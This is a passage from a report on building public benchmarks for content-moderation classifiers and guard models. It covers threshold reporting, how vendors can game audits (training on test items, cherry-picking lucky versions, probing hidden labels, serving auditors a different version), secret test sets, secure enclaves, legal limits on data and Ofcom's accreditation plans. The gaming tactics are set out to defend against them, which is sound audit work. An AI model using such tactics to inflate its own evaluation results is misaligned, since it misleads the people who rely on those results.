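DeepSeek's model beats gpt-oss-safeguard-20b by 12 points at the default settings. It catches far less harm than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at a 5% false-alarm rate, but is ahead again at 10%. Models that reason before answering tend to give scores very close to 0 or 1, so a stricter threshold discards many correct flags along with the false ones. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a reasoning guard model put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1 and kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harm at a 1% false-alarm rate.

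Reflection, the company behind Iris, also built the test and wrote the policy, which may favour its own model. That possible bias does not explain why its competitors change places in the ranking. Ovalle and colleagues set the thresholds on the same items they used for scoring, which can inflate a product's score, but a check on separate items changed no result at the 5% limit by more than 1.2 points.

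A public benchmark should first report each product's results at its default setting, then the share of harmful posts it catches at fixed false-alarm rates, and publish the full curve. The area under the curve is not enough, because two products' curves can cross, and the one with the larger area may catch less harm at a given false-alarm rate. Products that return only a verdict can be compared only at the settings they offer. The fixed rates should also suit the intended use. If 0.5% of posts are harmful, a 5% false-alarm rate produces nearly 10 false alarms for every harmful post, so a platform would need results at false-alarm rates of 1% or below.

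### The minimum results table

The entries below are invented. The first two groups have 680 acceptable and 680 harmful items each, and the third has 40 of each. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Group mentioned | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Threshold | Product version | Test date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | 10.0% (8.0–12.5) | 20.0% (17.2–23.2) | 0.50, default | 4.2 | 1 December 2026 |
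| Muslims | 15.0% (12.5–17.9) | 15.0% (12.5–17.9) | 0.50, default | 4.2 | 1 December 2026 |
| Disabled people | 10.0% (4.0–23.1) | 40.0% (26.3–55.4) | 0.50, default | 4.2 | 1 December 2026 |

The sample is too small to show that the product treats harmless posts about disabled people and Christians equally well, but without the intervals, a reader might conclude that it does. A buyer can estimate precision by combining overall error rates with the prevalence of harmful posts on their own platform.

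The intervals must also match the kind of accuracy being claimed. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's particular questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. *New Report*, a summary of that work by NIST, the US standards institute, shows that population accuracy needs wider intervals, and that two models can differ clearly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. Buyers of content-safety classifiers need population accuracy because they will be screening new posts.

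The published record for a general-purpose model should also include the exact instructions. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", Gemma 2's false-alarm rate on the morality dataset fell from 26% to 4%, and its miss rate rose from 6% to 46%.

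## How could vendors game the benchmark, and what prevents it?

A vendor can raise its benchmark score without making its product better for customers. It can train the classifier on the test items, submit many versions and keep the one that scores highest by chance, fix only the faults that auditors measure, or give auditors a better version than it sells. Auditors usually guard against gaming by keeping the test items secret. But they can test most commercial products only by sending the items to the vendor's servers, where the vendor can see them. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the labels.

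### Training on the test items

Anyone can download most of the datasets used in the audits described earlier. A vendor may train on them deliberately, or by accident when it collects text from the web or buys data from a supplier who copied them. The classifier then learns the answers to the test items, and its score no longer shows how well it would judge new posts.

The evidence that this contamination has affected content-safety classifiers is only suggestive. The 2024 audit raised this suspicion about Amazon's service and Perspective, which did unusually well on Civil Comments. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that one guard model's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones, although the new prompts may also have been harder. Research on general language models has controlled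 better for difficulty. *LLM Benchmark Datasets should be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites a 13% drop in a Mistral model's accuracy on a newly written equivalent of a well-known mathematics test.

Benchmark designers can make the public and withheld items about equally difficult by splitting one pool at random before they publish anything. Suppose each part has 1,000 items and a product gets about 90% of them right. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 2.6 points, so a product that scored 95% on the public items and 88% on the withheld ones has probably learned the public ones. All versions of one sentence should go into the same part, because if "I hate immigrants" is public, the same sentence about another group is hardly a new item.

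A small public sample is still useful because it shows vendors and buyers how annotators apply the policy, but vendors can also tune their products to its style. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Official results should therefore come only from withheld items.

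Tracer items can reveal that somebody trained on the public file. The usual tracer is a unique string of characters, which a chatbot trained on the file may be able to reproduce. This doesn't work for a classifier that returns only a score, so designers could instead invent a meaningless word, put it in 50 harmless sentences in the public sample and label those sentences harmful. A product that later flags new harmless sentences because they contain the word was probably trained on the file. A product that doesn't flag them may still have been trained on it, since a vendor who reads the file carefully can delete the tracers. Tracers are therefore better at catching accidental training than deliberate cheating. Designers would also have to warn users that the sample contains some false labels.

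### Submitting many versions

Suppose a vendor makes 100 versions of a classifier, each of which would judge 90% of all posts correctly, and tests them on the same 1,000 withheld items. Their scores will differ by luck. The typical size of the difference from 90% is the standard error:

standard error = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.95 percentage points

The best of 100 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true value. The vendor could therefore advertise an accuracy of about 92.4% for a version that is no better than the other 99. Real versions of one product make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the gain.

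Results for groups with few test items are easier to inflate. The invented results table in the previous section had only 40 acceptable items about disabled people, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. If a vendor tested 100 independent versions of its classifier, each with a true false-alarm rate of 10%, there would be a 77% chance that at least one raised no false alarms on those items.

In early 2025, companies could test private versions of their models on Chatbot Arena without publishing every score. Singh and colleagues, many of whom worked for Meta's competitor Cohere, found that Meta tested 27 private versions there before it released Llama 4 that year. The researchers also entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

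The simplest remedy is to retest the chosen version on new items, where the lucky version in the example would score about 90% on average. Singh and colleagues also want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing, for example to three versions per company at a time. If a vendor could test only three versions in total, its expected gain from luck would fall to about 0.8 points.

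Organisers can also restrict what each score reveals. If the items are public and only the labels are secret, a vendor could change its answer to one of 1,000 items, resubmit and see whether its accuracy rose or fell by 0.1 points. By repeating this for every item, it could work out all the labels. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a method that blocks this:

1. The organisers choose a margin, such as one percentage point.
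2. They score each submission privately and compare it with the vendor's best published score.
3. If the new score is better by more than the margin, they publish it, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
4. Otherwise they show the vendor its old score again.

Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder leaderboard's worst-case error grows very slowly with the number of submissions, k. For n test items, it is at most proportional to (log k / n)^(1/3). Under the method that Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, used at the time, the error can grow with √k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 could multiply the error by ten under Kaggle's method, but would multiply the Ladder's limit by only about 1.3.

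The Ladder's guarantee is loose, however. For 100 submissions and 1,000 items, its formula gives about 17 percentage points, even before multiplying by a constant. The method did much better in practice and showed only a small bias when Blum and Hardt attacked it. Organisers still have to choose the margin carefully, because a margin of one point would accept the lucky 92.4%, while a margin of three would hide a real improvement of two points.

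Vendors could also get around the method by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Organisers should therefore count submissions by company.

A benchmark for content-safety classifiers needs the Ladder less if auditors run the tests themselves. They could test each product version once, on a fixed schedule, and publish every result. Vendors would then have few chances to select a lucky score.

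### Improving only what the audit measures

Vendors may respond to an audit by fixing exactly what it measured. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit of face-analysis software, found that commercial products misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. It covered Microsoft, and a follow-up audit covered Amazon. Both companies then released new versions. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) retested both companies' products in October 2019, along with one from Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered. It used photographs of 80 celebrities, divided equally into four groups by skin tone and gender.

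The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups, in percentage points.

| Company | Earlier public audit of gender task | Gap in judging gender | Gap in judging age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 0.25 | 29.47 |
| Amazon | Yes | 0.50 | 29.10 |
| Clarifai | No | 19.10 | 11.21 |

The photographs differed from those in the earlier audits, so Microsoft and Amazon had probably done more than memorise the original test. But they had not achieved the same equality in judging age. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may encourage companies to fix only the tasks they cover, though three companies are too few to prove this. Clarifai's smaller gap on age is not impressive either, because it estimated age to within eight years only 55% of the time, compared with 74% for Microsoft.

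A vendor of moderation services could reduce its false alarms on English posts about Muslims but leave the same fault in French. It could also raise the threshold for any post containing the word "Muslim". The service would then flag fewer harmless posts but miss more abuse of Muslims. Auditors would notice this only if they reported the rates of both false alarms and missed abuse for the group.

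Designers can make narrow repairs less rewarding by changing part of the test. They could keep a fixed core, so that results remain comparable, and choose the other groups and languages at random in each round. Vendors would know all the possible groups and languages but not which ones would come up. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites an economic model that supports this approach. In the model, an evaluator announces that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting the results, and the people being evaluated spread their effort more widely. Choosing at random can work better than any fully transparent rule if those people dislike risk and know better than the evaluator where they could improve most easily.

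### Testing one version and selling another

A vendor could recognise an auditor's account and send its requests to a slower, more accurate model than the one customers use. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that a model listed on Chatbot Arena was the version its maker offered to customers. The tested version can also differ from the customers' version without any deception, because the vendor may update the model soon after the audit. Jigsaw updated Perspective without always telling users.

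The way users reach a system can also affect the result. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT in October 2025, once through their public websites and once through their APIs. One AI judge classed 18% of each chatbot's website answers as moderated, compared with 9% of Gemini's API answers and 13% of ChatGPT's. The exact rates are uncertain because the AI judges agreed poorly with people and with each other, but a separate classifier also found more moderation on the websites. The study tested chatbots' own answers, so it does not show that classifier vendors treat auditors differently.

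Auditors can check whether customers get the same version as the one tested by sending some items through an ordinary customer account and comparing the decisions with those in the announced test. If the two versions disagree on 1% of items, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one disagreement. Auditors should use the ordinary account first, because the vendor could recognise the items after the announced test. They should also send some items twice, since a few products may give different answers to the same text. For brand-safety tools, they would need an advertiser's account as well as the ratings available to publishers.

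Unannounced testing of chatbots is difficult. MLCommons (2026), a non-profit consortium that runs a chatbot safety benchmark called AILuminate, explains that thousands of harmful prompts would trigger providers' systems for detecting abuse. It therefore tests through channels agreed with the providers, who could then recognise the traffic as a test. Auditors of moderation services can test unannounced more easily, because ordinary customers also send harmful posts.

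### Secrecy and its costs

Withheld posts stay secret only until an auditor first sends them to a hosted service, because the vendor then receives the text and can keep it. The vendor does not receive the reference labels, but its staff could label the posts themselves. Contracts can forbid this, though auditors may have no way to verify compliance.

Auditors could look for signs that a vendor had trained on the withheld items. They would split the items at random into two halves, send one half in spring and send both in autumn. If the product scored much higher in autumn on the half sent in spring than on the new half, the vendor had probably trained on the earlier half.

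How much a test reveals to the vendor depends on the product. Auditors can run downloadable guard models on their own computers, so the developers never see the test items. Brand-safety tools are harder to test secretly because they rate pages at public web addresses. Auditors could collect the tools' ratings of newly published articles before having people label the articles. No vendor could have trained on those labels, but the auditors would need new articles for every round.

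In August 2026, several organisations tried a technical way to hide benchmark prompts from the vendor of a hosted model. AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI companies, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused AILuminate prompts inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that can prove which program it is running. AVERI and Google both approved the program before the model and the encrypted prompts entered the enclave. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that AVERI could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts. Google could not see the model's responses either, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

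AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that outsiders could not inspect all the code, and that Google's own services signed and verified the proof of what was running. The encryption added less than 5% to the computing work, but the legal agreements and code review took a lot of effort. The partners published no safety score. An enclave proves only which program ran during the test, so auditors would still need to check what customers receive.

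Keeping the test items secret also prevents outsiders from checking for labelling mistakes. As the earlier example showed, a few wrong labels can badly distort miss rates when harm is rare. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the items private while publishing what the benchmark measures and the evidence that it does so. They point to NIST, which keeps the images in its face-recognition tests secret but publishes its protocols and detailed results. Their proposal would let outsiders criticise a bad policy, but outsiders still could not find wrong labels.

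Organisers could address this by letting an outsider draw 500 of the 10,000 withheld items at random after the labels are final. They would publish those items with their full records and stop using them in tests. If reviewers found five wrong labels among the 500, the error rate for the whole set would probably be between 0.4% and 2.3%. Before testing, the organisers could also publish a digital fingerprint of the complete file. When they later retired and released the file, anyone could compute its fingerprint again and check that the file, including its labels, had not changed.

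### How AILuminate divides public and private

AILuminate tests chatbots' answers, but a benchmark for classifiers could copy much of its design. For each language, MLCommons has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private prompts for the official test. It also holds prompts in reserve. The table compares its main defences with what a classifier benchmark would need.

| Defence | AILuminate | Limitation for a classifier benchmark |
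|---|---|---|
| Withheld items | 12,000 private prompts per language, plus reserves | Hosted products receive the items during an ordinary test |
| Public sample | 12,000 practice prompts per language | A sample this large is also useful training data |
| Limited feedback | Grades on a five-point scale | Buyers need error rates |
| Rotation | Replacement based on how prompts perform | A change in performance has several possible causes |
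| Unannounced testing | Channels agreed with providers | Vendors can identify the test |

In April 2026, MLCommons announced a new process for replacing prompts. MLCommons will look for prompts that no longer distinguish between systems, that nearly every system handles well, or whose results closely track those of other prompts. After each change, it will check the balance of hazard categories and difficulty, then commission new prompts to fill any gaps. Every prompt will have a record of who wrote it, when and why.

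A prompt may stop distinguishing between systems because developers trained on it or because the systems improved. MLCommons could tell these causes apart by comparing results on used prompts with those on similar prompts held in reserve. If systems did equally well on both, training on the used prompts would be an unlikely explanation.

Replacing items can be inexpensive. The smallest design in the previous section had about 8,200 acceptable items with five labels each. Replacing a quarter of those items would take about 10,000 labels, which would cost $1,100 to $1,500 at the crowd rates given earlier. Replacing harmful items would cost more.

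Private prompts can also leak before a test begins. The appendix to *AILuminate* (2025) lists the risk that a supplier will sell the same prompts to several organisations. Contractors wrote the prompts for the first version, and MLCommons now plans to accept more from volunteers at its member organisations and from the public. This should make the prompts more varied, but more people will know some of them. If a volunteer works for a vendor, the benchmark would have to exclude that volunteer's prompts from tests of the vendor's products.

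MLCommons cites a score of 75 out of 100 for AILuminate's ability to remain useful over time, compared with a median of 5 among 26 benchmarks. The scores come from BenchRisk, a scheme described in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025). MLCommons calls the scheme independent, but the AILuminate paper's appendix contains what appears to be an early version of it. The scores are based on the risks BenchRisk identifies and the precautions benchmarks take, so they do not measure how much gaming those precautions have prevented.

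## Which laws, contracts and harms to people stand in the way of sharing the data?

The law allows a public benchmark but keeps some of the most useful material out of it. Nobody may put child sexual abuse images in a shared dataset, and copying news articles into one usually requires the publishers' permission. EU law also restricts what researchers may do with posts they obtain from platforms. Vendors' contracts can conflict with keeping test items secret.

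### Illegal images

In the United States and the United Kingdom, possessing an image of child sexual abuse is a crime with only narrow defences. The ban covers universities and companies as well as individuals, so benchmark organisers may not collect such images, show them to annotators or send them to a vendor.

A dataset that publishes web addresses instead of pictures can still direct people to illegal images. LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image generators, listed the addresses and captions of more than five billion pictures. In 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory checked it against databases of known child abuse images and, with help from child-protection organisations, confirmed more than 1,000 matches. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in 2024.

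A few organisations may legally handle child sexual abuse images, including the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. One of them could run vendors' software on its own computers and publish only the error rates. Organisers of other benchmarks should compare every picture they collect with digital fingerprints of known abuse images before annotators see it. Fingerprints don't catch new images, so annotators also need a procedure for reporting them.

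UK law makes it an offence to possess a document useful to terrorists, such as a bomb-making manual, but accepts academic research as a reasonable excuse. Distributing such a document can be a separate offence, so a public dataset should leave it out.

### Copyright in articles and videos

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access to them. UK law has a similar exception for non-commercial research. Neither exception lets researchers publish the copies, and the UK one forbids passing them to anyone else without the copyright owner's permission. US courts decide such questions case by case under fair use, so organisers there could not be certain in advance what the law allows.

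The simplest solution is to license articles from news publishers. Some may agree to provide a few thousand for testing, since they would benefit from more accurate brand-safety tools. The licence should cover use by vendors, because a "non-commercial" dataset would exclude the companies whose products the benchmark is meant to test. Organisers could also commission articles, though these may not resemble ordinary journalism.

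### Personal data and deleted posts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart give extra protection to information about people's religion, politics, health and sexual orientation. Posts about minorities often contain such information. Researchers may process it with suitable safeguards, but publishing it for anyone to download is much harder to justify.

Even with usernames removed, anyone can paste a post into a search engine and find its author. Rewording the post would hide the author better but could change how a classifier scores it. A post may also name the person it abuses, and republishing it would repeat the abuse. Organisers can replace that name with an invented one, as long as annotators check that the label still fits.

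Many researchers have therefore released only each post's identifier, the number that a platform uses to find it. Other researchers can use the number to download the post unless its author has deleted it. This respects the author's decision but shrinks the dataset. The Pew Research Center followed nearly five million tweets from spring 2023 and found that 18% were no longer publicly visible within about three months. More than 40% of the Turkish and Arabic tweets had disappeared. A set of 680 Arabic tweets, the number needed in the earlier example to detect a five-point bias, would have shrunk to about 400.

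The losses also distort the results, because platforms remove hateful posts more often than ordinary ones. Suppose a platform's classifier catches 80 of 100 hateful posts, and the platform deletes 40 of those 80. An auditor who downloads the remaining 60 will find that the classifier misses 20 of them, so it will appear to miss 33% of hateful posts when it actually misses 20%.

Lists of web pages become less usable over time too. Pew found that a quarter of the pages that existed at some point between 2013 and 2023 were inaccessible by October 2023. Publishers also edit articles after publication, so a list of pages should include a fingerprint of the text that annotators saw.

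### What EU law gives researchers

Platforms' terms often forbid automated collection, and several platforms have closed their research tools. X ended free research access in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) overrides some of these restrictions for services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. In August 2026, the list of such services grew to include ChatGPT and Reddit, the source of several datasets discussed earlier (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

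Article 40(12) of the Act covers data that anyone can see on the platform. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and use it "solely" for research on systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights. They don't have to work for a university or live in the EU.

X did not comply, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. Marsh and Seiling (2026) report in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that X accepted 4.7% of applications in May 2024 and had three part-time employees to assess them. It steered rejected applicants towards paid access, which cost at least $5,000 a month for the level that researchers were supposed to get. The Commission also decided that a contractual ban on scraping (automated collection) contradicts Article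 40(12) when a platform applies it to eligible researchers.

X has since promised them free access and an end to that ban. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted the plan in July and gave X six months, until January 2027, to carry it out. The Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, had judged the plan insufficient, partly because of how X proposed to audit the changes.

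It is unclear whether a public benchmark may include posts that researchers collect this way. A study of whose posts a platform wrongly removes would probably count as research on systemic risks. But if researchers put the posts in an open file, a vendor could use them to train a product. Marsh and Seiling point out that the Commission has not settled whether everything produced from the data must also serve only systemic-risk research. Sharing the posts only with other eligible researchers would be safer.

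Article 40(4) covers non-public data, which could include posts that users reported and the flags that a platform's software gave them. The procedure, laid down in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), took effect in October 2025:

1. Researchers at a recognised research organisation apply through an EU website, with a separate application for each platform.
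2. The regulator in the platform's home country, usually Ireland, has 80 working days to decide, though it can extend this.
3. If it approves, it orders the platform to provide the data under stated conditions.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, for example to protect trade secrets.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe applying for TikTok data on the day the website opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven criteria. It found, for example, that their team had not sufficiently justified its data request or shown that it could keep the data secure. The team also failed to prove its members' status because it submitted documents in the wrong language. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

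Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had still approved none by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), an account of a conference talk.

Researchers with an approved Article 40 application still could not put the posts in a public benchmark. Under the Irish regulator's guidance, Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), they may not share the data outside the approved team, even with reviewers, or reuse it for another project. The guidance is not legally binding, but ignoring it would be a serious risk. The team must publish its results free of charge, so it could report error rates for the platform's own classifier. It would probably need explicit permission to send the posts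 to an outside moderation service. Article 40 does not apply to brand-safety vendors, because it covers only very large online platforms and search engines.

### The UK's options

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows the UK government to create a similar scheme, but it has not yet done so. In July 2025, the communications regulator Ofcom set out three options in *Researchers' access to information from regulated services*. Authorities could clarify what researchers may already collect, platforms could be required to provide data directly, or an independent intermediary could vet researchers and manage their access.

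A taskforce of researchers, regulators and others has since recommended combining scraping, data donation and an intermediary. Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, wrote in September 2026 that the intermediary's governance, funding and technical design were still undecided. The taskforce also wants clearer guidance on scraping soon and, later, a law that protects researchers who scrape in the public interest.

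Data donation, in which people give researchers copies of their own platform data, seems the most useful of these for a public benchmark because donors can agree to publication. Donated chatbot conversations could also let benchmark designers test guard models on real use. But donors cannot consent for the people they write to or mention, and volunteers may differ from other users.

### Vendors' contracts

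Amazon's and Google's standard cloud terms have allowed customers to publish benchmark results if they disclose everything needed to repeat the test and let the company benchmark the customers' products in return. Auditors who use public datasets can easily meet the disclosure requirement, but an auditor who keeps a test set private would have to reveal its items or get a written exemption.

OpenAI's terms have forbidden customers from using its systems' output to develop competing models, and Amazon has had a similar rule for its AI services. Counting errors does not break such a rule, but if the auditor publishes the score for every item, a competitor could train a model on those scores. The auditor could publish the error counts openly and release the individual scores under a licence that forbids training.

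A vendor can also decide who gets an account. Researchers had to apply to use Perspective, and Hartmann and colleagues describe Jigsaw's acceptance criteria as opaque. Downloadable guard models avoid much of this difficulty. For example, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone run the model and publish the results.

Brand-safety tools are the hardest to test because vendors sell them to advertisers, agencies and publishers. An outside auditor with 1,000 well-labelled articles has no public service to send them to. A vendor could also keep its ratings out of readers' browsers, which would block the method that Smith and colleagues used. An auditor would then need a customer that is willing to share its ratings and has a contract that allows it.

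When an advertiser renews its vendor contract, it could ask for the right to share page-level ratings with an independent auditor. Each advertiser can do this alone, which avoids the joint action that US regulators object to. Advertisers whose vendors do not report ratings for individual pages would have to negotiate for those ratings too.

### Harm to the people who label

Labelling disturbing material can injure people. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said the work had caused post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions. A psychiatrist diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 former Facebook moderators involved in a Kenyan lawsuit against the company, so the diagnoses don't show how common PTSD is among moderators in general.

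Benchmark annotators would see far less of this material than full-time moderators do. The smallest design described earlier needs 41,000 labels for acceptable items. At the pace of Pachinger and colleagues' students, labelling them would take 310 to 410 hours, or three to four hours each for 100 people. Labelling harmful items would take more time, and graphic videos are likely to be more distressing than short comments.

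Researchers have tested some protections for people who review images. In a 2019 study at Google, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan found that showing images in greyscale eased the emotional impact on working reviewers, but fully blurred images were difficult to review. In a 2020 study, Das, Dang and Lease let people reveal parts of a blurred image when they needed to, which reduced the emotional impact without making their decisions slower or less accurate. Both studies measured immediate feelings, so they do not show whether the methods prevent lasting trauma.

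Blurring does little to protect annotators from hateful text, because they have to read it to label it. Organisers can warn them about the content, keep sessions short, pay for counselling and let them skip items without losing pay. Organisers should also record who skips which items, because if members of a targeted group skip the worst posts about that group, the remaining labels will underrepresent their views.

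### Release options

A benchmark can release different material in different ways. Licensed articles and sentences written for the benchmark can go in an open file. Real posts are better suited to gated access, where users apply and sign an agreement not to republish the data or train on it. The most sensitive items should stay inside a secure site, where the organisers run the vendors' software and release only the results, although this costs more.

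| Release option | Obstacles it removes | Obstacles that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Open text | Decay; outsiders' difficulty in checking labels | Copyright, personal data and illegal material; vendors can train on the items |
| Identifiers only | Most copyright problems; republication of deleted posts | Decay; platforms' limits on collection; links to illegal images |
| Gated access | Decay; part of the privacy risk | Copyright permission; the ban on sharing Article 40(4) data; illegal images |
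| Testing inside a secure site | Decay; publication of copyrighted or personal material; illegal images, if an authorised body runs the site | Vendors must supply their software; outsiders cannot freely inspect the items |

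## Who could run the benchmark, and what happened when a regulator tried to design one?

The host of a benchmark must be independent of the vendors, able to test their products and likely to last for many years. The UK regulator Ofcom considered taking on a similar role for software that detects terrorism and child abuse content. In December 2024 it proposed that such tools might have to pass independent tests on common datasets. In May 2026 it advised the government to rely on an audit of developers' documents instead, largely because testing would cost more and might deter developers from applying.

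Among the other possible hosts, the US standards institute NIST has the best method for testing software on secret data. But it developed that method to test face recognition software, where people rarely disagree about the right answer.

### What Ofcom proposed to test

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can order a platform to use particular software to find terrorism or child sexual abuse content. For child sexual abuse content, the order can cover private messages. Ofcom, or a body it appoints, must first accredit the software against minimum standards of accuracy, which a government minister sets on Ofcom's advice.

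Ofcom's *Technology Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (2024) set out two possible stages of accreditation. (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.) In the first, assessors would score a developer's evidence on technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. Tools that passed might then have to undergo independent tests. Ofcom thought the first stage might be enough, but recognised that it would mean relying on developers' own test results. Independent tests would show how tools performed on the same data under the same conditions.

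Ofcom planned ten test categories, five for tools that detect terrorism content and five for tools that detect child abuse content. In each group, the five categories would separate tools that analyse images, video, text, web addresses and hashes (digital fingerprints of known files). Each category would need both illegal and benign items.

Ofcom wanted the benign items to include many that resemble illegal content, such as legal pornography for testing tools that detect child abuse material, and religious material for testing some tools that detect terrorism content. It also expected to use a higher share of illegal items than a platform normally contains.

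The data would come from public datasets, specialist contractors and companies that Ofcom can require to provide information. Police forces might supply child abuse images under special agreements. Ofcom would divide each large source into groups, or strata, and sample from every group. For example, if 90% of a collection of benign pictures showed religious content, stratified sampling would stop those pictures from dominating the sample. Ofcom could also take extra items from strata that contained near-neighbours.

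Developers would not see the test data in advance, but they might already have trained their software on much of the same material, because few collections of child abuse images exist. Ofcom suggested running further tests before ordering a platform to use a tool, with data collected after the developer had submitted the tool. A public benchmark could also test tools on data collected after their submission.

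Ofcom planned to check a random sample of each dataset for duplicates, wrong labels and missing types of content, and to update the data as technology and online content changed. It would build the datasets one data type at a time and only later cover combinations such as memes, which pair a picture with text.

### The proposed pass marks

Ofcom rejected fixed pass marks such as 95% precision. It would not yet know where a platform would use the software or whether people would check its decisions. Different harms and types of service would also need many different pass marks, and the industry had no agreed minimum. A pass mark also means little unless it is tied to a particular dataset, because a tool with 75% precision on one dataset may have much lower precision on another.

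Ofcom therefore proposed to compare the tools with each other, and offered two ways to set the pass mark for each measure:

- The cut-off could be the 75th percentile, so that only about the top quarter of tools would pass on that measure.
- The cut-off could be 10% below the best tool's result.

Under either method, a tool would have to pass on its F1 score and at least one other measure, which could be speed. Ofcom illustrated the methods with seven invented tools. One, called Epsilon, caught 98% of illegal items but wrongly flagged 20% of benign ones, and it would have passed under the second method.

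Epsilon's precision was 59%, which implies that about 23% of the test items were illegal. On a platform where one item in 1,000 was illegal, only about one in 200 of Epsilon's flags would be correct. Ofcom said it would consider false alarms again before ordering any platform to use a tool, but the example shows that a relative pass mark can guarantee very little. Ofcom accepted that some poor tools might pass and some good ones might narrowly miss.

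These tests would also have given the public less information than a benchmark should. Ofcom planned to publish the pass marks and the names of accredited tools, but did not propose to identify the datasets it collected. Its list of measures included false-alarm and miss rates but no separate rates for different groups of people. The audit of documents would have covered fairness instead.

### What testing would cost

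Ofcom hired a consultancy, PUBLIC, to estimate the scheme's cost. The estimates appear in Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025). The last row of the table divides the lowest and highest first-year costs by the number of applicants assumed in each case.

| | Audit of documents alone | Audit and independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| First year | £233,000 to £1.8 million | £1.2 million to £9.3 million |
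| Recurring annual cost | £146,000 to £628,000 | £340,000 to £1.1 million |
| First-year cost per applicant | £5,600 to £30,000 | £28,000 to £153,000 |

Acquiring and preparing the test data would cost between £592,000 and £2.2 million. The range is wide partly because some organisations might share their data for free. Running the tests would add £91,000 to £520,000 per round.

Security accounts for much of the highest estimate. A secure testing facility on Ofcom's premises would cost £1 million to £4.5 million to set up. Cloud hosting would reduce the highest first-year estimate from £9.3 million to £5 million. The law does not forbid cloud hosting of child abuse images, but it would need exceptional safeguards, and many of the people PUBLIC consulted preferred a separate facility. The £5 million estimate is a better guide for a benchmark without such images. The lowest estimate may be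 too optimistic for a new organisation because it assumes that Ofcom's existing staff would do much of the work.

The number of applicants is also uncertain. The study's summary gives 40 to 80 per application period, while its detailed model gives 42 to 61 in the first year, from a pool of 106 suitable companies, falling to 36 to 57 in the third year and 32 to 54 in the fifth. These figures depend on only 11 interviews that PUBLIC held with potential applicants. About 63% of interviewees were willing to apply without conditions, and PUBLIC reduced its estimates by a fifth in case enthusiastic companies had been more likely to agree to an interview.

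If 42 to 61 companies applied and each entered one tool in one category, each category would have only four to six tools on average, so one strong or weak competitor could move the pass mark considerably.

PUBLIC also found that few organisations had both the skill and the independence to run the tests, since many experts work for large platforms or vendors. It found no standard or government-backed terrorism dataset, and some of the available material does not meet the UK's legal definition of terrorism. Whether a post meets that definition can depend on its author's intent or on how one interprets political speech. With more money, the organisers could pay for more labels, but they would still have to decide how to label such posts.

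### Why Ofcom chose the audit alone

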